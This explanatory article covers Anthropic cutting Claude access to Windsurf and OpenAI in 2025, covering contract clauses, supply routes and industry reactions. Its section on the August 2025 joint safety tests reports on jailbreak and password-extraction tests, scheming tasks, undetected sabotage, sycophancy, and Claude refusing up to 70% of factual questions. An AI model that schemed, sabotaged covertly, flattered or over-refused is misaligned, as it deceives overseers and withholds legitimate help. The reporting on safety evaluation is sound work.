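# Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude access from Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

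## How Claude is supplied and how access can be withdrawn

Anthropic is an American AI company, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, that develops a family of large language models called Claude. In 2025 it withdrew access to these models from two companies. In June, after reports that OpenAI would buy the start-up Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply to Windsurf, whose code editor of the same name lets programmers hand work to a language model. Around the start of August it revoked the access of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of its main competitors. Anthropic also sold its own coding product, Claude Code, an agent that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. It was therefore supplying models to companies whose products competed with its own.

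Anthropic's customers use Claude through an API, sending requests to servers and getting text back. Anthropic could withdraw access because its customers do not hold a copy of the model.

### The path of a request

When a programmer asks a coding tool to fix a failing test, the tool collects the code that looks relevant, adds the instruction and the toolmaker's standing directions for the model, and sends everything to the toolmaker's servers. Those servers specify a version of Claude, attach an API key (a secret string that identifies the paying account), and forward the request to Anthropic. Anthropic's servers check the key and confirm that the account has not used up its allowance, then run the model and return its answer. Often the answer is a request for something more, such as the contents of another file. The tool supplies it and the process repeats, so one instruction can lead to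 dozens of requests.

Anthropic can restrict a toolmaker's access to Claude in several ways. If it disables the toolmaker's API key, requests fail immediately for every user of the tool. If it cuts the capacity allotment (how many requests and how much text the account may send per minute), the tool still works but turns users away at busy hours, which for a popular product may be nearly as disruptive as losing access. It can also keep the account open but remove one model from those it may use. Withholding early access to new models has a slower effect. A toolmaker left out of the preview can't start work on a new model until its release, when competitors that tested it in advance can already offer it to users.

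The standard contract gives a customer little protection against the milder of these measures. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agreement that governs API keys for businesses, Anthropic supplies Claude "as available" and doesn't promise any amount of capacity or a particular model. Customers have even less protection for pre-release services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a supplement to the main agreement, make these services temporary and cap Anthropic's liability for them at $1,000 or the customer's last 12 months of fees, whichever is less. If Anthropic reserves a model or feature for members of a special access program, it can end the program, or one customer's place in it, with whatever notice the program's rules provide, which may be none.

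### Three routes to the same model

The simplest way for a toolmaker to get Claude is first-party access, in which it buys capacity directly from Anthropic, pays for what it uses, and serves all its users through its own account. Because they share that account, a single decision by Anthropic affects all of them.

A toolmaker can instead get Claude through a third-party inference provider, a company that serves the model under an arrangement with Anthropic, such as Amazon on its Bedrock platform or Google on Vertex AI. The customer pays the provider, at Anthropic's rates unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the September 2024 Bedrock terms (Anthropic, 2024), the customer still enters a contract with Anthropic as well as with Amazon, and accepts the same ban on building competing products. Anthropic cannot read the customer's prompts on Bedrock, but it receives figures on the volume of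 use and may require Amazon to suspend the customer. Using a provider also means that a second company's decisions can interrupt the service.

Customers who buy Claude through a reseller also depend on the reseller for access. In mid-2025, US government agencies could buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft under an adapted version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. If Carahsoft failed to pay Anthropic, Anthropic could cut off the agency's access and had no duty to take the agency on as a direct customer afterwards.

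Under a bring-your-own-key (BYOK) arrangement, each user opens an account with Anthropic, pastes a personal key into the tool and pays Anthropic directly, often on top of a subscription to the tool. An organization that does this comes under the commercial terms. For individuals, the consumer terms that Anthropic's Irish subsidiary used from May 2025 contained a similar ban, covering products that compete with Anthropic's services, the training of models, and resale. But a programmer who uses a key to write payroll software is not competing with Anthropic. To stop a tool that runs this way, Anthropic would have to turn away its own paying customers or find a technical way to block the tool.

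Anthropic prefers users to hold their own accounts in at least one setting. According to its *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code, Anthropic requires companies building the agent into their own products to keep every sign-in method available, including the user's own API key. It also limits how they can pay for or resell the usage. Companies can agree different terms with Anthropic on both points.

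| Route | Who pays | Who holds the contract with Anthropic | Who can cut off supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party access | The toolmaker pays Anthropic | The toolmaker | Anthropic |
| Third-party inference provider | The toolmaker pays the provider | On Bedrock, the toolmaker, alongside its contract with Amazon | The provider, or Anthropic by instructing the provider |
| BYOK | Each user pays Anthropic | Each user | Anthropic, account by account |

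Anthropic does not offer Claude as open weights, a form of supply in which the developer publishes a model's trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer of an open-weight model can attach a licence, sue those who break it, and decline to publish the next model, but it cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded. Users pay for their own hardware or pay a hosting company, which can cut off its customers.

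### The competing-use clause

Section D.4 of the commercial terms is a single sentence in three parts. Under part (a), the competing-use clause, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including by training competing AI models or reselling the Services. These two uses are only examples, because the parties agree elsewhere in the document that "including" is not limiting. Under part (b), a customer may not reverse engineer the Services (work out from the outside how they are made) or duplicate them. Under part (c), a customer may not help anyone else do any of this, which would cover a customer who collects Claude's answers and passes them to a lab for training. Unsuccessful attempts are also prohibited.

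Part (a) ends with an exception for what Anthropic has "expressly approved". The exception apparently applies to all of part (a), not only to reselling, which is mentioned just before it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) had the same exception in January 2024, directly after the ban on training competing models, and did not mention reselling. Anthropic can therefore apparently license a customer to do things that part (a) would otherwise forbid, including building competing products. Part (b) has no such exception, so a customer who wanted permission to reverse engineer Claude would need a signed amendment.

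The current terms are dated 17 June 2025. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a record kept by a service that monitors companies' legal documents, shows no change between May 2026, when monitoring began, and October 2026. The government edition that was circulating in July 2025 has the same wording in section D.4. This wording therefore applied when OpenAI lost its access. Windsurf lost most of its direct supply about two weeks before 17 June, under an earlier edition, but this clause was probably almost the same. The May 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) has the same notice periods and the same prohibitions, except for the one on resale, which Anthropic added between that edition and the summer of 2025.

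The clause's scope depends on the word "competing", and ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* notes that the agreement does not define it. In the first section of the agreement, Anthropic permits customers to power their own products with Claude, which covers a company that builds a coding assistant on it. On an ordinary reading, that assistant also competes with Claude Code, which Anthropic lists among the offerings that the commercial terms cover.

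The two provisions can be reconciled by reading the clause more narrowly, so that it covers a customer who uses Claude to build a rival, by training on its answers or having it write the rival's code, but not a product that merely calls Claude and pays for each call. The wording does not rule out this reading, but a customer would be unwise to rely on it. The parties agree that neither of them counts as the drafter, which weakens the usual argument that a court should read an unclear term against the side that wrote it. They also agree that a delay in enforcing a right does not waive it, so years of tolerating coding tools would not by themselves prevent Anthropic from objecting. Disputes go to arbitration, so a public ruling on what "competing" means is unlikely to come soon.

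The clause also applies to more customers with each new kind of product Anthropic sells, even if its wording stays the same. When Anthropic sold little besides a model and a chatbot, few of its business customers competed with it. Once it released a coding agent, the clause, read literally, also applied to makers of coding tools, who are heavy buyers of Claude. In practice, most of these customers keep their access because Anthropic chooses to keep selling to them.

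OpenAI's own restriction is narrower. The May 2025 version of its services agreement forbids customers to use output from its models to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, and a copy from May 2026 has the same wording. A coding tool that runs on OpenAI's models can therefore compete directly with OpenAI's own coding products without breaking this rule, as long as the output is not used to develop a rival model. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made exceptions for models that sort or classify data, as long as customers did not distribute them to others, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. A rival laboratory could still break the rule by using a chatbot's training code to develop a model, because that code is also output.

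Google's non-compete terms for its Gemini models likewise cover only competing models. The terms of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are at least as restrictive as Anthropic's and bar enterprise customers from using its services to help develop any similar or competing product. OpenAI and Google therefore restrict how customers may use a model's output to make other models, while Anthropic and xAI restrict what kind of business customers may build.

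### Notice, suspension and termination

Under Anthropic's standard terms, either side may terminate the contract for convenience, that is, without giving a reason. The customer can do so as soon as it gives notice, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. To terminate for a material breach, Anthropic must also give 30 days' notice and describe the breach, and the contract continues if the customer fixes the breach in that time. Anthropic can terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the supply.

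Suspension is much faster, with no minimum notice. Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or one of its users is violating section D.4. It may also do so in response to an attack on its systems, a breach of its usage policy, a legal prohibition, a material increase in the cost of supply, or the loss of a vendor needed to provide the service. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer has cured the problem, "where curable". A customer can cure a breach of a usage rule by stopping the conduct, but if the product it sells is itself the violation, it may be able to cure the problem only by leaving the market.

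A customer whose access is suspended has limited remedies. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes, including lost profits. Each side's liability for other claims under the agreement is limited to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for the duty to defend each other against certain third-party lawsuits. A customer who disputes a decision must first try to settle informally, and can start arbitration 45 days after giving notice of the dispute. Either side may ask a court for an injunction in the meantime, but a toolmaker with a few days' warning would probably use that time to find another source of capacity.

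OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave customers somewhat more protection against termination. Customers bought for a fixed term, and OpenAI had no general right to end the agreement early without cause. It could terminate if the customer failed to cure a material breach within 30 days, became insolvent or ceased business. However, its power to suspend access was close to Anthropic's. OpenAI could suspend a customer for violating the agreement, and could do so without prior notice where reasonably necessary.

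Anthropic's standard terms contain no change-of-control clause, which would let one side end the contract when the other gets a new owner. Customers may not transfer the contract without Anthropic's consent, but a company whose shares are bought ordinarily remains the same legal customer, so no transfer takes place. Anthropic would have little need for a change-of-control clause in that situation, since it could end the contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason, or suspend access sooner if it reasonably believed the customer was helping its new owner build competing models. Large customers can also negotiate their own contracts, with guaranteed capacity, longer notice or a change-of-control clause, and the published terms don't show what those contracts contain.

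## Windsurf loses direct access, June 2025

### From takeover reports to cutoff

Windsurf began in 2021 as Codeium and took the name of its code editor in April 2025, according to Garfinkle's *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (2025). The editor offered models from several developers, and Windsurf recommended Claude to its users. By mid-April there were rumours that OpenAI would buy the company, heise online reported in *OpenAI has apparently bought AI code startup Windsurf* (2025). On 5 May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay about $3 billion, though the deal had not closed. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agrees to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

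By then, the two sides had reportedly signed a letter of intent and agreed how to divide the price among Windsurf's investors, according to TelecomLive's *Why and how Microsoft may have ‘killed’ OpenAI’s $3 billion acquisition*. On the day of the Bloomberg report, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, posted "Big announcement tomorrow!" on X, but no news came the next day, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. OpenAI later confirmed to Garfinkle that the deal had included an exclusivity period, which began in May and kept Windsurf from pursuing other options. Neither company confirmed a purchase at the time, and Windsurf remained independent.

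Anthropic launched two Claude 4 models, Opus and Sonnet, at a developer conference on 22 May. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that they were available immediately (Willison, *Live blog*, 2025). Windsurf said the same day that Anthropic had not given it direct access to them. According to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025), three rival tools had direct access at launch: Anysphere's Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Windsurf users who wanted Claude Sonnet 4 had to supply their own Anthropic API keys.

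On 3 June Mohan announced on X that Anthropic was also withdrawing almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the previous generation of models, Claude 3.x. He said Windsurf had received less than five days' notice (Blumberg, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf’s Access to Claude Models*, 2025). The cut covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. Because Windsurf had never received direct access to Claude 4, it now had almost no direct access to any Claude model.

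### What still worked

Windsurf said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner Cognition now publishes, that it had some Claude 3.x capacity from third-party inference providers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It reserved this capacity for paying users and warned them of possible shortages while it brought more online. Free users and those on a Pro trial lost direct access to the Claude 3.x models and could use them only with their own API keys.

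Windsurf also tried to move some of the demand to other models. It cut the price of a message to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from one plan credit to 0.75, and it had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on promotion, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Windsurf had released its first in-house models, the SWE-1 family, weeks earlier. Paying users could run the main one without spending credits, according to Cognition's *Changelist* (2025), so they had at least one alternative that did not depend on an outside lab's API.

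| | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet before the cutoff | The same models after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 4 until mid-July | Claude Sonnet 4 from 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Through Windsurf | Through Windsurf, with possible shortages | BYOK | Through Windsurf |
| Free users | Through Windsurf | BYOK | BYOK | BYOK |

Anthropic had therefore restricted Windsurf's supply of Claude but had not blocked its use in the editor. It left a little first-party capacity in place, and there is no sign that it asked other providers to refuse Windsurf. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest, reported that Windsurf soon found other providers for the 3.x models. Anthropic's spokesman, Steve Mnich, pointed out to TechCrunch that Windsurf users could still reach Claude 4 with an API key, which meant paying Anthropic directly.

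BYOK was a poor substitute for many users. Windsurf charged a set number of credits per message, but Anthropic charges API customers for the amount of text the model reads and writes, which grows quickly when an agent works through a large codebase. Akshat Agarwal, Windsurf's vice president of product and strategy, said users of other tools with API pricing had reported spending the equivalent of a Windsurf Pro subscription in a couple of hours. He was promoting Windsurf's own prices when he said this, in TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), but Windsurf users who spoke to TechCrunch in June also complained that BYOK cost more and was harder to use.

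### Anthropic's reasons

Mnich said that Anthropic was focusing on long-term partnerships that would serve developers more widely. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, was more direct at a TechCrunch conference that week. He confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, though it expected more from Amazon, and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

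Neither man accused Windsurf of breaking Anthropic's terms in these remarks, and Windsurf did not mention any such accusation. Yet Windsurf got less than five days' notice, while Anthropic's standard terms require 30 days to end a contract. Anthropic may have cut Windsurf's allotment without ending the contract, or the two companies may have negotiated different terms.

The capacity shortage was plausible, and moving Windsurf's traffic to other providers would have relieved some of the load on Anthropic's own capacity. A shortage would explain why Anthropic had to limit some customers' access, but not why Windsurf was one of them when Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot had received Claude 4 on launch day. Price was apparently not the obstacle, since Mohan said Windsurf had been ready to pay for the full capacity.

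A preference for lasting customers fits the facts better. OpenAI had its own models and good reason to steer Windsurf's users towards them, so Anthropic could expect to lose much of this business if the purchase went through. According to VentureBeat, Kaplan cited Cursor as the kind of partnership Anthropic wanted. Windsurf had already said in its statement on the cutoff that it had clearly told Anthropic it meant to keep Claude among its recommended models. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have honoured that intention after a purchase.

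Competing with Claude Code cannot have been enough for a toolmaker to lose access to Claude, because Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot also competed with it and kept theirs. Copilot's owner, Microsoft, had even invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster*. Windsurf differed from these tools because OpenAI itself seemed about to buy it.

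Kaplan's remark about selling to OpenAI assumed a purchase of Windsurf that had not happened and never did. Anthropic had reason to expect one, given how far the talks had reportedly gone, but Windsurf was still an independent company in early June. OpenAI also apparently had its own API access, which Anthropic left in place until around the start of August. Kaplan may have been thinking of scale, since Windsurf resold Claude to a large user base.

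The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Claude's output from reaching OpenAI, directly or indirectly. Kaplan did not give this reason in his reported remarks. The restriction would have been a weak way to achieve it, because Windsurf's editor still received Claude's answers through other providers and users' own API keys, although probably in smaller volumes.

### Reactions

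Mohan called the decision disappointing and objected particularly to the short notice. In its statement, Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity" and warned that Anthropic's conduct "will harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf". Neowin pointed out that Windsurf did not explain how. Windsurf most likely meant that other toolmakers would now have to worry about losing a model because of who might buy them. A Windsurf spokeswoman, Payal Patel, told TechCrunch that the decision made it harder to offer users a choice of models.

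The company also played down its dependence on Claude. Much of the statement covers features Windsurf built itself, such as how the editor gathers context from existing code, and the company describes building a product around someone else's model as the easy part. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement, in which Windsurf rations access to Claude and promises to look for more. The Decoder noted the counterargument that such features matter little if the model writes poor code, but added that the leading models were by then close in quality.

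Some users cared more about the model than the editor. The blogger davidsj, in *Gloves off, knives out*, had mostly used Claude in both Windsurf and Cursor and found the news "somewhat disconcerting". He expected to need Cursor or another tool to keep using Claude for coding, but he also thought he would now try Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner than planned. He did not consider using his own API key in Windsurf, at least at first. His reaction shows that even a partial restriction could cause Windsurf to lose users, and that it could also reduce use of Anthropic's models.

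In *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant argued that any application built on a model could come to compete with the model's developer. He expected model developers to move into applications for higher margins and squeeze out their own customers, and compared this to Amazon making cheap copies of products that sold well on its marketplace. Another participant replied that selling model access by the token was already profitable and scaled well. Anthropic did sell a competing application, but Kaplan's account and the continued supply to Cursor suggest that Windsurf's prospective buyer mattered more in this case.

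Neowin predicted that toolmakers would trust model developers less and would respond by offering a wider range of models or training their own. Windsurf was already doing both. It released its SWE-1 models in May, before the cutoff, so the loss of Claude 3.x cannot have prompted them.

### The purchase fails and access returns

OpenAI's exclusivity period ended in July without a purchase. On 11 July Google announced that it was hiring Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of Windsurf employees for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google paid about $2.4 billion for the hires and a licence to Windsurf's technology but took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Jeff Wang, previously head of business, became Windsurf's interim chief executive.

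Most explanations of the failed purchase centre on Microsoft, whose agreement with OpenAI would have given it access to Windsurf's intellectual property. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) attributes the collapse largely to concerns about that access, while *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* calls them a partial cause.

Cognition announced on 14 July that it was buying Windsurf. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, said Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). In a joint video with Wu, Wang said Windsurf was "friends with Anthropic again". By 16 July, six weeks after Mohan's announcement and almost eight weeks after the Claude 4 launch, all paying users had first-party access to Claude Sonnet 4, including its Thinking version.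 Free users still had to bring their own keys.

The timing is good evidence that ownership was the deciding factor. Cognition also sold a coding agent that competed with Claude Code, but Anthropic already supplied it with Claude 4 directly. Anthropic may have had more computing capacity by July, but that would not explain why Cognition could promise full access on the day it announced the purchase. Wang gave the same explanation in August, telling Axios that Anthropic "looked at us differently" because it thought Windsurf was with OpenAI. By then he was trying to repair relations with model developers and presented Windsurf as a neutral company that could switch to whichever model offered the best value.

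### Effects on Windsurf's business and the OpenAI deal

VentureBeat counted the cutoff among the "most damaging blows" to Windsurf that summer, but gave no figures for lost users or revenue. Techzine thought that limited access to Claude was holding Windsurf back as it tried to catch up with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both were guesses, but reasonable ones, because Windsurf's users valued Claude highly.

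The available evidence points to frustrated users more than to lost business. Agarwal told TechTalks that Windsurf had seen no significant drop in usage, though the return of Claude was its users' "#1 request and frustration". Wang wrote in *The Next Chapter*, a note to employees about the sale, that enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter and that Windsurf had hundreds of thousands of daily users. Neither statement suggests a collapse, but both men had an interest in presenting the company as healthy, and a quarterly growth rate could hide a bad few weeks in June.

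Two published revenue figures suggest a decline but don't establish one. Techzine reported annual revenue of $100 million in April, and Cognition gave annualized sales of $82 million in July, almost a fifth less. The figures come from different sources and may not measure the same thing, and a real fall of that size would be hard to reconcile with what Agarwal and Wang said. Even if revenue did fall, the departure of Windsurf's founders and the uncertainty over its sale could also have put customers off.

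The cutoff may have saved Windsurf some money in the short run. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes Windsurf's gross margins as strongly negative, mainly because the company paid more for models than it charged its users. Free users brought in no direct revenue, and Windsurf no longer had to pay for the Claude requests they made with their own API keys. It would lose revenue later if fewer of them went on to buy a subscription.

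There is less reason to think that the cutoff caused the OpenAI deal to fail. The expected announcement did not come in early May, more than two weeks before the Claude 4 launch and about a month before Windsurf lost most of its Claude 3.x capacity. Losing Claude may have made Windsurf less attractive to some buyers, but OpenAI could have put its own models in the editor. Axios and ITPro attribute the failure to OpenAI's difficulties with Microsoft and do not mention the loss of Claude as a cause.

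## OpenAI loses access, August 2025

### The cutoff and the two companies' statements

News that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access came out on 1 August 2025, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). Access may have ended slightly earlier, since Crouse dates only the announcement. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, the next main model behind ChatGPT. Crouse still described it as forthcoming on 4 August, and OpenAI (2025) later dated the launch to early August, so it launched only days after the news of the cutoff.

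Both companies gave statements to Wired, which broke the story, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* quotes them. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesman, said Claude Code was so popular that it was no surprise OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that companies across the industry test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. She said OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, "considering our API remains available to them".

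Nulty complained about the use of coding tools, while Wong defended a different activity, testing, in which a company sends prepared prompts to a model and scores the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and prompts about sensitive subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. This fits Wong's description, but OpenAI's staff could also have written code with Claude, and Wong did not deny that in her quoted remarks.

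Neither company has published evidence that would settle the matter. Anthropic presumably had records of the requests, but it has not shown how many OpenAI employees used Claude Code, for how long, or whether any of the resulting code went into GPT-5. OpenAI has not published an account of how its staff used the tool.

Some outlets nevertheless reported more than Nulty had alleged. Windows Report's *Microsoft rival Anthropic accuses OpenAI of misusing Claude to train GPT-5* put training in its headline, although the article describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had gone beyond evaluation. The Deep View, a newsletter, reported as fact that Anthropic had caught OpenAI "using Claude to build GPT-5". Crouse wrote that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code to test GPT-5, but Nulty said only that they had used it before the launch. To train GPT-5 on Claude, OpenAI would have had to use Claude's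 answers to set the model's parameters. Nulty did not allege this in his quoted remarks, and no public evidence shows that it happened. The mistake may have come from the competing-use clause, which several outlets quoted alongside the allegation and which mentions training as an example.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to act when it did. The Decoder pointed to reports that OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to beat its competitors at programming, where Claude Code had been ahead. But if Anthropic hoped to hold GPT-5 back, it acted too late to achieve much. Tom's Guide thought OpenAI had probably finished its early comparisons by then. Anthropic had also been reluctant to supply OpenAI before anyone mentioned a breach. Kaplan said in June that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd.

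### Four uses under the competing-use clause

Whether OpenAI broke Anthropic's standard terms depends on what its staff did with Claude. (The two companies may have negotiated a different contract, but Nulty referred only to "our terms of service".) ChatGPT competes with Claude on any reading of the clause, though the word "competing" is less clear for makers of coding tools. The words "to build" can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a customer breaks the clause only if Claude's output goes into the competing product, for example as code or training data. On a broad reading, using Claude to improve the product is enough, even if none of Claude's output ends up in it.

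The clause does not mention benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models. On the narrow reading, running one on Claude is allowed. On the broad reading, whether it is allowed depends on why the tester wants the scores. A laboratory that publishes a ranking of models is only measuring them, but one that repeatedly compares an unreleased model with Claude and then works on the areas where it is behind is using the scores to build a competitor. OpenAI's reported comparisons before the GPT-5 launch may have been of this second kind. Running a benchmark would not normally break the separate ban on reverse engineering.

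Comparing safety behaviour raises the same question. A tester might send Claude and GPT-5 the same dangerous requests and record which model refuses. If the tester publishes the results or tells Anthropic about a flaw, the test has little to do with building a competitor. But if OpenAI used Claude's refusals as a guide in adjusting GPT-5's, it would be improving a competing product, because businesses care about how a model handles such requests. Unless Anthropic had agreed to the test, prompts that ask for illegal material could also break its usage policy, which is a separate ground for suspension.

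The clause clearly covers an engineer who uses Claude Code to write part of ChatGPT or the software that trains GPT-5. It is less clear how it applies to other code OpenAI's engineers write. A script for processing expense claims is hardly part of a competing product, but a tool that displays GPT-5's test results is closer to one, because the model's developers rely on it. OpenAI's technical staff probably used Claude Code for some work on its products, given their jobs, but Nulty did not say so.

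OpenAI employees using personal Claude subscriptions would have come under Anthropic's consumer terms, which had a similar ban. Ending OpenAI's API access would not in itself have closed those accounts.

The clause most clearly covers training a competing model on Claude's answers, which it mentions explicitly. Customers own the text Claude produces for them, as ConductAtlas notes in its summary of the terms, but they still may not train a competing model on it, because the clause limits how they may use the service regardless of who owns the results. The clause probably also covers having Claude grade another model's answers and then training that model on the grades. It would be hard to apply to a laboratory that trains on web pages containing text other people wrote with Claude, since the laboratory did not use Claude to get that text.

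### The promise of access for evaluation

Nulty also said Anthropic would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which he too called standard practice. The Decoder reported the promise but wrote that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. But the quotation in Tom's Guide names OpenAI, and Crouse understood it the same way, so Anthropic apparently meant to include the company.

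If so, Anthropic did not object in principle to the testing that Wong defended, and the remaining dispute was about coding. Nulty's promise also suggests that Anthropic either reads the clause narrowly for tests or is willing to approve them as an exception. But the clause requires express approval, and a spokesman's remark to a magazine may not be enough. OpenAI would have been safer with a written agreement that set out which models it could test, how many requests it could send and who would decide what counted as an evaluation. Nulty's quoted remarks do not cover any of these points.

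Evaluation access is also hard to police. An API key that can run a benchmark can normally also be used to write code, and a laboratory could train a model on the benchmark answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that anyone who can send a model enough test questions can also collect material for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's answers. Anthropic could reduce the risk by giving OpenAI a separate evaluation account with a limit on volume.

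### The safety tests published in August 2025

On 27 August, less than four weeks after the news of the cutoff, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used its own internal tests with few changes, and neither tried to rank the models exactly. They wanted to learn what kinds of harmful behaviour the models would attempt in deliberately difficult situations, not how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

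OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, usually with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Each company relaxed some safeguards that operate outside its models and would have interfered with the tests. An ordinary API customer could not count on this, so the tests depended on the companies' cooperation as well as on access. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's testing software supported best.

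OpenAI's tests of Claude covered four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Test | Result for the Claude 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the operator's instructions over the user's | Attempts to extract a secret password or phrase, and conversations in which a user pushes the model to break its instructions | Perfect scores on passwords, like o3; slightly better than o3 when instructions conflicted |
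| Resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden content) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | Generally robust, but with slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Factual questions without web access | Few invented answers, but refusals on as many as 70% of questions |
| Scheming (breaking rules or deceiving people to reach a goal) | 13 simulated tasks, each run 100 times | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall; almost no difference between the two companies |

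Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they appear. OpenAI's testers had developed the conversations with conflicting instructions by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. This probably raised Claude's score. On jailbreaks, OpenAI checked many of the answers by hand and concluded that errors by the automated grader explained most of Claude's apparent deficit. But the Claude models did answer harmful questions more often than o3 when the questions were rephrased to ask how people had done something in the past.

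The models handled uncertainty differently in the test of factual questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more things up. In the scheming tests, one task required a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then gave it a strong reason to use the tool anyway. Reasoning did not reliably make the models more honest, and Opus 4 did worse with it.

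Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. VentureBeat reported that the Claude models were better at carrying out undetected sabotage in simulated tasks.

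Each company therefore published at least one result in which a competitor's model did better than its own. The exercise also shows that evaluation is difficult to separate from product development. OpenAI said that the exercise had led it to re-examine some of its own tests, and that Anthropic had found weaknesses in areas OpenAI was already working to improve. It reported progress in several of these areas with GPT-5. It did not say that Anthropic's findings had caused the improvements, but a laboratory that learns of a flaw through a safety test will naturally try to fix it in its next product.

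The tests were also small compared with the amount of text used to train a large model. The jailbreak test used roughly 1,200 prompts per model, and the scheming test used 1,300 runs of several steps each. Anthropic could probably allow tests of this size while keeping OpenAI's usage limit too low to collect a large training set.

The revocation probably had little effect on the exercise, because most of the work seems to have been done before it. Anthropic had launched the two Claude models on 22 May, and the OpenAI models were those that ran ChatGPT before GPT-5 replaced them in early August. In its report, OpenAI thanks Anthropic's researchers for their collaboration and does not mention the lost access. Engadget found the collaboration intriguing given the dispute, but did not report any effect on the tests.

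### Contacts since August 2025

Neither company appears to have announced that Anthropic restored OpenAI's general access, or confirmed that OpenAI kept using Claude for evaluations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which lists the company's research up to July 2026, includes no follow-up to the joint tests. Anthropic continued to study OpenAI's models, and in October 2025 it published research that used more than 300,000 queries to test how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI weigh conflicting values. This is consistent with Wong's statement that OpenAI had left its own API open to Anthropic.

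Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic and OpenAI had at times evaluated each other's models before release. The tests they published in August 2025 covered only models that were already public, so either the companies also ran unpublished tests or Fortune described the published ones inaccurately.

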